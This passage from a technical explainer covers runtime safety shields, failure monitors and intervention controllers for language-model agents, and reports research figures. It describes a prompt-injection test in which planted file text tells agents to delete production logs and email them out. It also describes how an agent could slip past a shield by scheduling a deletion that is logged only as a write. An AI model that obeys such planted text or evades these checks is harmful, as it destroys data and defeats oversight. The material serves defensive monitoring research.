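V_k(s) is the highest probability of harm within *k* calls from state *s*. It is always 1 in an unsafe state and 0 after a halt. With no calls left, it is 0 in every other state too.

Suppose an agent works either in *staging*, where it tests changes, or in *production*, where the live files are. The third state, *deleted*, means that it has destroyed live files. These probabilities are invented:

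| State and call | To staging | To production | To deleted | Risk within one call | Risk within two calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Staging: clean up** | 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.040 |
| **Staging: switch to production** | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.812 |
| **Production: write** | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.905 |
| **Production: delete** | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.990 |

With one call left, the worst choice in *staging* is to clean up, so V₁ is 0.02. In *production* the worst choice is to delete, so V₁ is 0.9. With two calls left, an agent in *staging* can do far more harm by switching first:

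0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.812

The switch destroys nothing itself, so a check of single calls would give it a risk of zero.

If the shield forbids deleting in *production*, the riskiest call left there is a write, with a risk of 0.05. The risk within two calls from *staging* then falls to 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.047. That meets a limit of 5%, but only for a two-call task. Over ten calls, an agent that switches to *production* and then keeps writing would have about a 37% chance of destroying live files.

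### Replacing the unknown probabilities

In practice nobody knows these probabilities, so Baheri and Wei estimate them from logs and add a margin for error. For each combination of state and call, they consider every set of probabilities whose total difference from the recorded frequencies is at most

β = √[(2/n) × ln((2^k − 2) × R / δ)]

Here *n* is the number of recorded outcomes, *k* is the number of possible outcomes, *R* is the number of combinations to estimate, and δ is the accepted chance that at least one of these sets misses the true probabilities. The calculation uses the most dangerous probabilities in each set, which usually means moving a probability of β/2 from the safest outcomes to the most harmful one.

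Suppose writing in *production* destroyed live files in 5% of 400 recorded calls. With four combinations and δ at 0.05, the calculation would use a risk of 13%. With 10,000 recorded calls, it would use 6.6%. If the logs contain too few examples of a call, the calculation uses the worst outcome on its list. A deletion that nobody has recorded therefore counts as certain to do harm if harm is on that list.

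The engineer has to choose *n* before looking at the logs and discard any extra examples. Otherwise the sample size could depend on the results, for instance because an agent stops using a tool after it fails. If all the assumptions hold, the final figure is an upper limit, with confidence 1 − δ, on the risk from any agent behind the shield, so the company can replace the model without recalculating the limit.

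A greedy procedure chooses which calls to forbid. It starts by permitting everything. While the calculated risk is above the limit, it tests the effect of forbidding the worst call in each state that the worst agent visits. If no single ban is enough, it chooses one by weighing the reduction in risk against how often an agent doing the task would use the call. It also keeps the goal reachable where it can. In the example, if the task required writing in *production*, it would forbid deleting and permit the switch. The procedure always finds a shield that meets the limit, since permitting only HALT has zero risk, but it may forbid more than necessary.

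In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) present a more flexible shield for unknown probabilities. It tracks how much of the permitted risk remains and lets an agent take a risky action while enough is left. They prove that the shield permits every policy that stays within the risk limit under the worst probabilities in the model. However, they collect samples from a simulator, whereas Baheri and Wei designed their method for logs that a company already has.

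### Tests on a grid and in a file system

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a grid of 49 squares with an unsafe block of nine squares in the middle. An agent had 16 moves to get from one corner to the opposite corner, and each move slipped with probability 0.16. They knew the true probabilities, so they could compare the certified limit with the real risk.

For each of two log sizes, they drew 100 separate sets of logs and built a shield from each. The true worst-case risk was below the certified limit every time.

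| Logged episodes | Limits that held | Average certified limit | Average true worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2,500** | 100 of 100 | 7.6% | 0.2% |
| **12,000** | 100 of 100 | 7.4% | 0.8% |

A method with 95% confidence could have failed about five times in a hundred, so these limits are very cautious. This caution makes the shield forbid more moves. In one test with 12,000 episodes, it forbade 50.5% of the combinations of square and move, but it would have forbidden only 25.5% if it could have used all the recorded moves.

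The second environment was a simulated file system. The agent had to get confirmation and then write a change in a production directory. It could do harm by giving itself access to production before confirmation and then writing or deleting there. It could also do harm by deleting files elsewhere and then sending data out. The logs came from 4,000 episodes of a scripted agent that never took either route. Baheri and Wei built five shields from these logs and tested each against an agent that tried to do harm:

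| Shield | Certified risk | Harm by the hostile agent | Combinations forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Treats the estimates as exact ("plug-in")** | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| **Certifies only the logged agent** | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| **Forbids anything seen fewer than ten times** | None given | 0% | 80.2% |
| **Bayesian estimate** | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| **Baheri and Wei** | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

The scripted agent succeeded 99% of the time with all five. The plug-in shield failed because it treated harm that had never happened as impossible.

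The logs may have contributed little to the successful shield, though. It forbade only four of the 96 combinations, and the certified risk of zero suggests that this blocked every listed path to harm. A programmer with the same lists of possible outcomes could probably have written those four rules without the logs. The probabilities matter more on the grid, where even a sensible move can slip into the unsafe block.

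### Seven agents behind one shield

Baheri and Wei then put the same shield in front of seven agents, the scripted one and six versions built on small Qwen2.5 language models. In 39 of each agent's 150 episodes, the first file it read contained an instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. When an agent proposed a forbidden call, the shield blocked it and asked again. After four blocked calls in a row, the shield ended the run. The table shows five of the seven agents. "Fixed" means the model always chose its most likely answer, and "varied" means it did not always do so.

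| Agent | Unsafe without the shield | Success without the shield | Success with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scripted** | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| **Qwen2.5-1.5B, fixed** | 70.7% | 0% | 0% |
| **Qwen2.5-3B, fixed** | 78.7% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B, fixed** | 20.7% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B, varied** | 21.3% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

With the shield, none of the 1,050 episodes ended in harm. Like the perfect score for Munirathinam's halting program, this mostly follows from the design, because the shield had already removed the routes to harm in this simulation. The test mainly confirms that the software worked.

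The shield's effect on useful work differed between models. Without the shield, the 3B model changed its access rights before asking for confirmation. When the shield blocked that call and let the model try again, it often asked for confirmation and finished the job. Halting at the first forbidden call would have prevented these successes. For the 7B model with fixed answers, the shield blocked only the 39 deletions that the planted instruction had requested, and the success rate didn't change. The 1.5B model never succeeded, and with the shield it always ended in a safe halt.

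But the task never required a deletion, so the test doesn't show how often the shield would obstruct an agent with a good reason to delete something. Both environments were also tiny, and the models date from 2024. In principle a stronger model makes no difference, because the limit already assumes the worst permitted behaviour, but in practice it is more likely to find a route to harm that the engineer overlooked. For example, it might write a script that deletes the live files at midnight, and the shield would miss the danger if it recorded this only as a write.

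### Choosing the facts

The calculation relies on the Markov property, so the facts and the proposed call must capture everything in the transcript that affects what happens next. Baheri and Wei tested this by checking whether the outcomes of the same call in the same state depended on the previous state. They found no sign of such dependence in any of the combinations of state and call they could test, 160 on the grid and 15 in the file system. When they removed the confirmation fact from the state, they found this dependence in four of seven combinations.

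The logs can therefore show that the facts are inadequate, but not that they are good enough. The test covers only calls that appear in the logs, so it couldn't check the dangerous routes in the file system. It can also miss a dependence on events several steps earlier.

Baheri and Wei can allow for a small error by adding at most *Tη*/2 to the risk, where *T* is the number of calls and *η* is how much the probabilities can vary with the history. Even an *η* of 0.02 could add 10 percentage points over ten calls, twice the 5% limit they used in the file system.

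Leaving out history can also make a shield useless without making it unsafe. Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness*, consider a filter that can correct an agent's proposal as well as block it. Suppose the right correction to a proposed deletion depends on which folder the user mentioned earlier. If the state doesn't record the folder, the filter has to find one correction that is safe whichever folder it was, and there may be none. In their most extreme example, with only two possible histories and two possible proposals, the filter can't certify any state.

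Adding facts also has a drawback, because each one doubles the number of possible states, and the logs must cover every call the agent should be able to make in each state it uses.

Some facts also require judgment. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) compares a daily limit on transfers with a ban on emailing personal information to people who aren't on an approved list. A program can add up the transfers exactly, but only a fallible judge can decide whether an email contains personal information. If the judge misses the information, the shield will record a leak as a safe email, and the certified limit won't include it.

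### Missing outcomes and unsafe halts

The list of possible outcomes has to be complete, because the calculation gives any unlisted outcome a probability of zero. At PocketOS, an engineer who shared Crane's mistaken belief about the token would probably have left deletion off the list. Logs can reveal a missing outcome only after it has happened.

An engineer who is unsure could list every state as a possible outcome of every call, which is safe but very restrictive. With 4,000 recorded examples per combination, the formula would then count each file-system call as carrying a roughly 5% risk of harm, so a single call would use up the whole limit.

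The environment also has to respond to every agent in the same way. A file system probably does, but a manager who is asked for confirmation may give it more often to a more persuasive model than to the logged agent. Comparing logs from several models could reveal such a difference, though not for a model that the company hasn't used yet.

The assumption that halting is safe fails for jobs such as the customer transfer, where a halt at the wrong step leaves customers paying twice. Ordinary logs may not show this if nobody has stopped the job at that step. An engineer could classify double charging as an unsafe state, but then HALT would no longer be safe in every state.

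In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) replace a dangerous action with a safer one instead of refusing to act. They used trial and error to train a monitor and a fallback that chooses the safer action, based on outcomes such as collisions and bankruptcy. They report that the system kept language-model agents away from these outcomes in simulated driving and online shopping without reducing task performance. In the customer transfer, a fallback might finish copying and deleting the records before it stops. But some states may have no working fallback, so the designer would again have to calculate which ones.

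### Reachability inside a language model

Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, apply the idea to a model's internal states while it writes. Instead of yes-or-no facts, they use the long list of numbers that represents the latest token, a word or part of a word, in one of the model's layers. The unsafe set contains text that a separate program classifies as offensive. Their method, BRT-Align, trains a small neural network to estimate the lowest safety score that the text will reach if the model keeps writing:

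V(z_t) = min(ℓ(z_t), ℓ(z_{t+1}), …, ℓ(z_T))

Here z_t is the internal state at token *t*, and ℓ is 0.5 minus the classifier's probability that the text so far is offensive. A value of zero or less raises an alarm.

On Llama2-7b, the monitor caught 98.5% of offensive answers and wrongly flagged 25% of the others. About 14% of the model's answers to one set of test prompts were offensive, and at that rate about four in ten alarms would be correct. Across the models tested, the alarm came an average of seven to ten tokens before the offensive text. That is only a few words, so the response would have to be automated.

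BRT-Align can respond by trying small random changes to the internal state and choosing the one with the highest estimated value. On prompts that had produced offensive answers, this made 54% to 85% of answers inoffensive, depending on the model. However, the same classifier defined success in both training and testing, so some of the improvement may come from text that merely avoids the classifier's triggers. The answers also became less coherent; for example, one included a question about how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

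Karnik and Bansal say that a value of zero or less makes a harmful answer inevitable. They assume that the model always chooses its most likely next token, and in that case the claim would be true of the exact value. But many chatbots choose tokens partly at random, and the network only estimates the value. The estimate is often wrong, as shown by false alarms on a quarter of the harmless answers. Like SafetyDrift's forecast, the value also describes what the model will do if nobody intervenes, so it doesn't mark a point of no return.

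*Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) calls the safe set from a learned value function only a "candidate", because it may contain states that lead to failure. The paper tests the function on sample states and raises the safety threshold to allow for its errors, which limits the share of states above the new threshold that are unsafe. Lin and Bansal (2023) developed guarantees of this kind for robots and similar systems in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*. These guarantees are weaker than one that holds in every state, since an attacker can search for the exceptions.

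The probability of harmful text can also be calculated without training a network. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) builds a tree of a model's likely continuations, labels each ending as harmful or harmless, and works backwards to the prompt. The result is exact for that tree, but it depends on the labels and leaves out any continuation that isn't in the tree. The tree also grows quickly, reaching almost ten million endings with five options at each of ten steps.

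Internal states may be even less useful for predicting an agent's actions. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* found that two runs with the same beginning had indistinguishable internal states until their inputs differed. Before an agent opens a note with a planted instruction, a monitor therefore can't use the agent's internal state to predict that the note will hijack it. The file-system shield worked without predicting the hijacking, because it blocked the deletion whatever the agent's reason for proposing it.

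## E-valuator and Learn then Bet: early alarms with a limit on false ones

A shield blocks only the routes to harm that its designer listed. To catch other routes, an overseer depends on a monitor, often a second language model that scores the run after every action. The overseer must decide how bad a score has to be to stop the run, and each new score is another chance to stop a good run by mistake.

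### How false alarms add up

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 2% of good runs at each check, and its mistakes at different checks are independent. Then the probability of at least one false alarm in *n* checks of a good run is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Checks | Good runs stopped |
|---|---|
| **1** | 2% |
| **10** | 18% |
| **50** | 64% |
| **100** | 87% |

Real monitors tend to repeat their mistakes, so the total usually grows more slowly than this. An overseer could divide the permitted rate among the checks, so a 5% limit over 100 checks would allow 0.05% each. But nobody knows at the start how many steps a run will take, and a threshold that strict would miss many bad runs.

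More accurate probabilities don't solve the problem either. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, give an example with a single check. The monitor gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% a 50% chance, and both figures are correct. Stopping every run with a chance below 1% gives a false alarm rate of about 50%, because the low-scoring group is so large that it contains about half of the runs that would have succeeded.

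### The likelihood ratio and the 1/α threshold

E-valuator turns the scores of any monitor into an alarm with a limit on false ones. After each step it calculates how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one:

M_t = p_fail(S₁, …, S_t) / p_success(S₁, …, S_t)

S_t is the score after step *t*, and M₀ is 1. Wald's test uses the same kind of ratio. Because M_t covers the whole history, the scores can depend on one another.

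The payments run from earlier can serve as an example, counting a bad run as a failing one. A warning multiplies M by 5 and a clear check multiplies it by 5/9, the same factors we used for the odds. If the limit α on false alarms is 5%, the alarm goes off when M reaches 1/α, or 20.

| Check | Result | M |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Warning | 5 |
| **2** | Clear | 5 × 5/9 ≈ 2.8 |
| **3** | Warning | 2.8 × 5 ≈ 13.9 |
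| **4** | Warning | 13.9 × 5 ≈ 69, so the alarm goes off |

To see why 20 is high enough, imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets at every check that the run is bad, so that M is the money she holds. In a good run, a warning comes 10% of the time and multiplies her money by 5, while a clear check comes 90% of the time and multiplies it by 5/9. On average her money is multiplied by

0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 5/9 = 1

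She therefore expects to have £1 after any number of checks, and this is still true if she plans to quit on reaching £20. If she reached £20 in more than one good run in twenty, her average would be above £1. This is Ville's inequality:

P(M_t ever reaches 1/α in a good run) ≤ α

The limit on false alarms holds however long the run lasts. Statisticians call a running score an e-process if it is never negative and its average in good runs is at most 1, whatever rule decides when to stop. The likelihood ratio is the e-process whose logarithm grows fastest on average in failing runs, which helps the alarm go off early.

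The limit on false alarms doesn't account for how bad each kind of mistake is. In the payments example, a threshold of 20 stops a run if the first two checks both give warnings or if any three of the five do. This rule stops 1.6% of good runs and 53% of bad ones, and its expected loss is 0.250 per run. The best rule stops 8.1% of good runs, but its expected loss is lower, at 0.174. When harm is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, a 5% limit is too strict.

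### Why a 5% limit needs 59 successful runs

For a real agent, nobody knows the two probabilities in the ratio. E-valuator estimates the ratio from past runs with a simple statistical model, which predicts from the scores so far whether the run will succeed:

M_t = (1 − g_t) / g_t × π / (1 − π)

Here g_t is the predicted probability of success and π is the share of past runs that succeeded. If 60% of past runs succeeded and this run's predicted probability of success is now 6%, M is (0.94/0.06) × (0.6/0.4), or 23.5.

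If the model is wrong, M may grow too fast in good runs, and Ville's inequality no longer applies. E-valuator therefore takes its threshold from a separate set of past runs:

1. Keep only the runs that succeeded.
2. Record the highest M that each of them reached at any step.
3. Sort these values and set the threshold near the top.

A run sets off the alarm if and only if its highest M exceeds the threshold, so this procedure accounts for repeated checks. The limit on false alarms holds even if the estimated ratio is poor, although the monitor will then catch fewer failures.

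How close to the top the threshold must be depends on the number of runs. Suppose the overseer wants a false alarm rate of at most 5%, and wants to be 95% confident of it. The most cautious threshold the data can supply is the highest value among the *n* successful runs. It is too low only if all *n* runs happened to come from the lower 95% of the distribution, which has probability 0.95ⁿ. The overseer therefore needs

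0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

That means at least 59 successful runs. With 58, E-valuator sets the threshold to infinity and never raises an alarm. With 59 it has to use the highest value, and from 93 it can use the second highest. Stricter limits need many more runs:

| Limit on false alarms, with 95% confidence | Successful runs needed |
|---|---|
| **10%** | 29 |
| **5%** | 59 |
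| **1%** | 299 |
| **0.1%** | 2,995 |

These runs serve only to set the threshold. Sadhuka and colleagues used half of their past runs for that and the other half to estimate the ratio. With the same split, having 59 successful runs for the threshold would take about 118 successful runs in total, plus failed runs. They got good results with a few hundred runs, but the results varied more with 100.

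### E-valuator on six datasets

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator with three agents on six sets of questions, three in mathematics and three in medicine and other subjects. The scores came from either Claude Haiku 3.5, which is an older model, or a small model trained to grade reasoning steps. Neither distinguished successful runs from failing ones well, with results between 0.59 and 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

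E-valuator kept within the limit on all six datasets. The detailed results for HotpotQA, which requires agents to combine facts from several articles, use a very loose limit of 40%:

| Method | False alarms | Failing runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor's own score, threshold of 0.4** | 60% | 84% |
| **Estimated ratio, threshold based on Ville's inequality** | 41% | 84% |
| **E-valuator** | 31% | 78% |
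| **Monitor's own score, calibrated threshold** | 12% | 36% |

The last method also stayed within the limit but caught fewer than half as many failures as E-valuator, partly because it raised fewer alarms overall. Choosing at random between the two thresholds for the monitor's own score, in the right proportion, could match E-valuator's false alarm rate of 31%. It would catch 55% of failures, compared with E-valuator's 78%, so the history of scores adds useful information.

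The token savings are less impressive. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, stopping runs early used 84% of the original tokens and kept 86% of the correct answers. Skipping a random 16% of the questions would have kept 84% of the correct answers with the same number of tokens. The best result on any dataset was 90% of the correct answers with 80% of the tokens, which is clearly better than skipping questions. Many of the alarms on MATH came right after the agent's first action, which suggests that the monitor was often detecting hard questions rather than mistakes.

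### Learn then Bet

E-valuator can detect a bad-looking score history, but it can't identify what the agent did wrong. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead learns a monitor made of rules that people can read. The rules are built from a pool of 5,356 yes-or-no facts about a prefix, such as whether the agent has edited a file at least three times. A rule matches when all of its facts are true, and the monitor matches when at least one rule does. The final monitor has seven rules, one of which matches if the agent has repeated a failed action at least twice in its last five steps.

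A computer search looks for rules that match during most of a failing run but less of a successful one. In 180 training runs by a small coding agent, the best set matched at most 68% of the steps so far in 31 of the 34 successful runs, at every point from step 50 onwards. In 59 of the 146 failing runs, it always matched at least 88%. The reference level, p₀, is the midpoint, 0.78. During a new run, the evidence is

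E_t = E_{t−1} × exp(λX_t) / (1 − p₀ + p₀ × exp(λ))

where E₀ is 1, X_t is 1 if the monitor matches at step *t* and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bet. With λ at about 0.328, a matching step multiplies the evidence by about 1.065 and any other step multiplies it by about 0.77. If 78% of steps matched at random, the average multiplier would be 1, as in the gambler's fair bet. The run stops when the evidence reaches 100, which is 1/α with α at 1%.

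This alarm is slow. Even if the monitor matches at every step, the evidence doesn't reach 100 until step 73, and each step without a match cancels the evidence from about four matches.

Chen and colleagues tested the monitor on another 120 runs on bugs from SWE-bench Lite:

| | No early stopping | Learn then Bet |
|---|---|---|
| **Successful runs kept** | 22 | 19 |
| **Failing runs stopped** | 0 of 98 | 29 of 98 |
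| **Success rate among runs allowed to finish** | 18.33% | 21.59% |
| **Tokens saved** | – | 34.46% |

The agent fixed three fewer bugs but used about 24% fewer tokens per bug fixed. Stopping three of the 22 successful runs gives a false alarm rate of 13.64%. With so few successes, the true rate could be from about 3% to 35%.

The method stops nearly 14% of good runs even with α at 1%, because α covers only the error that the betting adds. The settings also allowed one successful run in ten to match too often, and the full limit is higher still if the training set is small or if replacing one run with another changes the rules a lot. Chen and colleagues had a computer check their proofs, so the doubts are about the assumptions rather than the mathematics.

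Readable rules let a reader see why an alarm was wrong. In one false alarm, the agent had already changed the required setting, but the monitor's rules kept matching. One active rule counts errors in the first 20 steps, and those errors never drop out of the count. The other matches when the agent has repeated itself less than twice in its first 50 steps, which doesn't look like a sign of failure. With only 34 successful runs to learn from, the search may have picked up a coincidence.

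### How early the alarms come

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network on the final outcomes of past runs to predict whether the current run will fail within a chosen number of steps. It sets the alarm threshold for a false alarm rate of 10%. On WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, predicting failure within three steps caught 51% of failing runs, but on average less than 4% of the run remained when the alarm went off. Predicting failure at any later time caught 66%, with an average of 40% of the run remaining.

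*StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes small language models to read an agent's last three steps, first at step 5 and then every three steps after that. It trains them to flag every part of a run that eventually failed. BAGEN, another system from 2026, estimates whether a run will finish within its budget. Liang and colleagues object that a run can exceed its budget and still succeed, so using this estimate to stop runs may end some that would have succeeded.

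In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) had three language models read complete failed runs and rate how relevant each turn was to the failure. The models rated only 5% to 11% of the turns highly relevant, and the first of these came, on average, 59% to 84% of the way through the run. If that is typical, an alarm that comes much earlier has to rely on weaker signs, such as the difficulty of the task. Their alarm, α-STOP, balances accuracy against delay rather than setting a fixed limit on false alarms.

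The table shows PrefixGuard's results for predicting failure at any later time. Its last column counts missed failures as leaving nothing.

| Monitor and data | False alarms | Failing runs caught | How early |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PrefixGuard, WebArena** | 9.1% | 65.7% | 40% of the run left |
| **PrefixGuard, τ²-bench** | 10.8% | 87.8% | 55% of the run left |
| **PrefixGuard, SkillsBench** | 10.1% | 69.6% | 56% of the run left |
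| **PrefixGuard, TerminalBench** | 10.9% | 87.9% | 62% of the run left |
| **StopLoss, SWE-bench Verified** | 1.0% | 5.0% | 64.5% of the cost left (median of eight correct stops) |
| **StopLoss, SWE-bench Pro** | 27.8% | 43.5% | – |
| **Learn then Bet, SWE-bench Lite** | 13.6% | 29.6% | Step 73 at the earliest |
| **α-STOP, three sets of conversations and two of agent runs** | No fixed limit | Best overall accuracy of 77.5% to 94.3% | Depends on the setting |

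An alarm with a high detection rate can still be useless if it comes too late. Huang and colleagues also tested a simple detector of unusual activity, which caught every failing run on three of the four benchmarks, but on average only 4% to 8% of the run remained by then.

The monitor's own cost matters too. Liang and colleagues calculate that early stopping lowers the cost of each success only if

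share of cost avoided > monitoring cost as a share of the total + share of good runs stopped

Their coding agent cost $28.44 for 425 runs on SWE-bench Verified. Judging those runs with GPT-5.6 Sol would have cost $33.20, compared with $0.44 for StopLoss. But a cost comparison can make a monitor look good even when it stops many runs that would have succeeded. On SWE-bench Pro, StopLoss stopped 40 of 144 such runs, and the cost per remaining success still fell by 24%.

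### Choosing between accuracy and speed

With α-STOP, the user chooses a weight α between 0 and 1. This is a different quantity from the false alarm limit in E-valuator. The stopping rule then maximises

J_α = E[α × reward for a correct prediction − (1 − α) × cost of delay]

One would expect a higher weight on accuracy to make the alarm wait longer, and for an exactly optimal rule this is a theorem. Let A and D be the average reward and the average delay cost of the best rule for weight α, and A′ and D′ those for a higher weight α′. Write k for (1 − α)/α and k′ for (1 − α′)/α′, which is smaller. Each rule is at least as good as the other for its own weight, so

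A − kD ≥ A′ − kD′

A′ − k′D′ ≥ A − k′D

Adding the two lines gives (k − k′)(D′ − D) ≥ 0. Since k is larger than k′, D′ can't be smaller than D. Raising the weight on accuracy therefore never lowers the average cost of delay.

A trained rule is only approximately optimal, and Baidya and colleagues present their idealised analysis as motivation rather than a guarantee. But in their tests, raising α generally led to later alarms, so an operator can adjust the timing of a trained monitor's alarms by changing α instead of training another monitor.

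However, their measure of accuracy treats a false alarm and a miss as equally bad. For a run that could cause irreversible harm, the operator would have to change the reward as well as the weight.

### New tasks and new agents

The guarantees of E-valuator and Learn then Bet assume that future good runs resemble past ones. StopLoss shows what can happen when they don't. Liang and colleagues set its threshold much as E-valuator does, using the highest score from each of 90 successful runs and aiming to stop at most 5% of good ones. With the same model doing the work, StopLoss stopped 1.0% of good runs on one new benchmark and 27.8% on another. Successful runs on the second benchmark were longer, with a median of 16 steps instead of 13, which gave the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. Their scores may also have been higher.

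E-valuator's 95% confidence would not have prevented this, because it covers the risk of an unlucky sample of past runs but not the risk that the work has changed. PrefixGuard lacks even the first protection, since its 10% limit holds only on average over possible samples. On τ²-bench, its false alarm rate was between 10.8% and 13.1% at all six prediction ranges, even though the calibration and test runs came from the same benchmark. All six used the same calibration runs, so this is closer to one unlucky sample than to six separate failures.

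Changing the agent causes a similar problem. Liang and colleagues trained StopLoss on runs by GPT models, and it was worse at predicting failures by Claude Sonnet 4.6. On SWE-bench Verified, after they adjusted the threshold for Claude, StopLoss caught none of the 99 failing runs. A company that replaces its agent's model would therefore need at least 59 new successful runs before it could claim the 5% limit again.

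The alarm also distorts the data for later calibration. Suppose the overseer updates the threshold every month from runs that finished successfully. The alarm stopped the good runs with the highest scores, so they are missing from this data, and the new threshold will tend to be too low and stop more good runs the next month. Letting a random sample of flagged runs finish would correct this, which is reasonable for a coding test but not for payments to suppliers.

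### A limit on misses instead

All of these monitors learned to predict whether an agent would fail at its task, mainly to save computation or get help sooner. But an agent can cause irreversible harm while completing its task, and a failed run, such as one that never finds a bug, may waste money without damaging anything. Huang and colleagues checked 265 successful customer-service runs against five rules on matters such as order status and refunds, and found violations in 21. The shop's software had rejected an action in 16 of those runs, but not in the other five. A monitor trained on task outcomes would learn to treat all 21 as good.

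Sadhuka and colleagues suggest that E-valuator could later be used to detect harmful runs early. For that use, missing a harmful run is more serious than raising a false alarm, and a limit on false alarms does not limit misses. A monitor that never raises an alarm would meet the limit, and Learn then Bet still let 69 of 98 failing runs continue. The limit also does not determine what share of alarms will be correct, which depends on how rare harmful runs are, as it did for SafetyDrift.

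Sadhuka and colleagues note that a user can swap the two hypotheses and limit misses instead. The overseer then treats each run as harmful until the evidence shows otherwise, and the agent must wait for clearance before taking an irreversible step. But the calibration runs now have to be harmful ones, so a 5% limit on misses with 95% confidence needs at least 59 past runs that caused harm. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, the company would expect to go through about 59,000 runs, and suffer the harm 59 times, before it could set that limit.

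A company could instead stage harmful runs in a sandbox, for example by planting malicious instructions in the files the agent reads. The limit would then apply only to harmful runs like the staged ones, so it would not cover kinds of mistakes nobody had thought to stage, such as using a token that turned out to allow deletions.

Even with known probabilities, a limit on misses delays a lot of good work. In the payments example, a clear check is 1.8 times as likely in a good run as in a bad one. Five clear checks multiply the ratio to 18.9, just short of the 20 that Ville's inequality requires, so no payment would go out. An exact calculation is less strict. Only 3.1% of bad runs pass all five checks, so the overseer could release the payments after five clear results and stay within the limit, but 41% of good runs would still have to wait for someone to review them.

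## Two runs with the same risk: predicting whether intervention helps

Even an alarm with a strict limit on false alarms predicts only how a run will end if nobody steps in. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs that both have a failure score of 0.82. A stronger agent could take over run A and finish the task, but run B will fail no matter who takes over. An overseer who sees only the score has to treat the two alike, and will either waste a handoff on B or abandon A.

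### The value of each action

Let Q_a(h) be the expected result of choosing action *a* at prefix *h*, including its costs. For an intervention *i*, such as a handoff, this is the intervention value. Its advantage is the difference from continuing:

τ_i(h) = Q_i(h) − Q_continue(h)

Suppose success is worth 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, and a handoff costs 0.05. Continuing either run is then worth 0.18 − 0.82 = −0.64. If the stronger agent would succeed 90% of the time in A and 5% of the time in B, the values are:

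| Run | Continue | Hand off | Quit | Advantage of handing off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | −0.64 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.39 |
| **B** | −0.64 | −0.95 | 0 | −0.31 |

The overseer should hand off A and quit B, but it can't determine this from the failure score alone, which describes only the "Continue" column. The advantage alone isn't enough either when quitting is possible. For example, a run worth 0.50 if it continues and 0.19 if handed off also has an advantage of −0.31, but the overseer should let it continue.

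A score is sufficient for control if some rule that sees only the score picks a best action at practically every prefix. Zhang and colleagues measure what an insufficient score *g* loses as

Gap(g) = V* − V_g

where V* is the average result of choosing the best action at each prefix, and V_g is the best average that a rule based on *g* can achieve. If A and B are equally common, an overseer who can tell them apart gets (0.75 + 0)/2 = 0.375. With only the score, handing off both gets −0.10 and quitting both gets 0, so the gap is 0.375.

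Recalibrating a score can't separate two runs that have the same score, because they will also have the same new score. Developers often recalibrate to improve a score, so that, for example, about 82% of runs with a score of 0.82 fail. This doesn't help with runs whose scores differ slightly either. If the recalibration function *T* is strictly increasing, T(g(h)) is above T(t) exactly when g(h) is above *t*, so every threshold on the new scores flags the same runs as a threshold on the old ones.

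### Prefix branching

Ordinary logs show the result of the action somebody took, but not of the alternatives. Zhang and colleagues get the missing results by prefix branching:

1. Record a run and choose a step.
2. Replay the run up to that step, and keep the replay only if every step matches the original.
3. Let the agent continue from there and record the result.
4. Return to the same point and do the same for each alternative.
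5. Train a controller to predict these results from the prefix alone.

The finished controller chooses one action without first trying any of the options. Shen and colleagues also restarted agents from many points in a run, but measured only how often continuing succeeded. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a related method that changes one step of a recorded run and reruns everything after it to find out how much that step affected the outcome.

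The main tests used ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, with two small language models from 2024 as agents. The intervention handed the run to the simulation's built-in planner, which ran until it finished the task or reached the 20-step limit. Regret is the average difference between the result of the best branch and the result of the action the controller chose. The first five controllers below used the same information, type of model and type of threshold rule, and differed only in their training label. The last one predicted two values and compared them.

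| Training label | Regret, main test | Regret, steps spread over the run |
|---|---|---|
| **Whether continuing fails** | 0.513 | 0.295 |
| **Value of continuing** | 0.451 | 0.245 |
| **Whether the intervention succeeds** | 0.124 | 0.081 |
| **Advantage of intervening** | 0.152 | 0.148 |
| **Value of intervening** | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| **Both values** | 0.069 | 0.095 |

Changing only the label from failure to intervention value therefore removed about four-fifths of the regret in the main test. Predicting one number worked this well partly because the planner was very capable, so a run it couldn't rescue was usually worth quitting. When the researchers limited the planner to two or three steps, the labels based on the intervention alone did worse on average than the failure label. Predicting both values still helped, so it looks like the safer choice when the intervention is unreliable.

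Among prefixes with a failure score above 0.7, intervening was the best action for 46% and quitting was best for 48%. An overseer who responded to them all the same way would be wrong more than half the time. Recalibrating another score, the agent's own stated confidence, cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left its regret unchanged at 0.318.

Running both the continuation and the handoff took about twice as long as running the continuation alone. But in a separate test with four actions, running a quarter of the extra branches kept 92% of the improvement.

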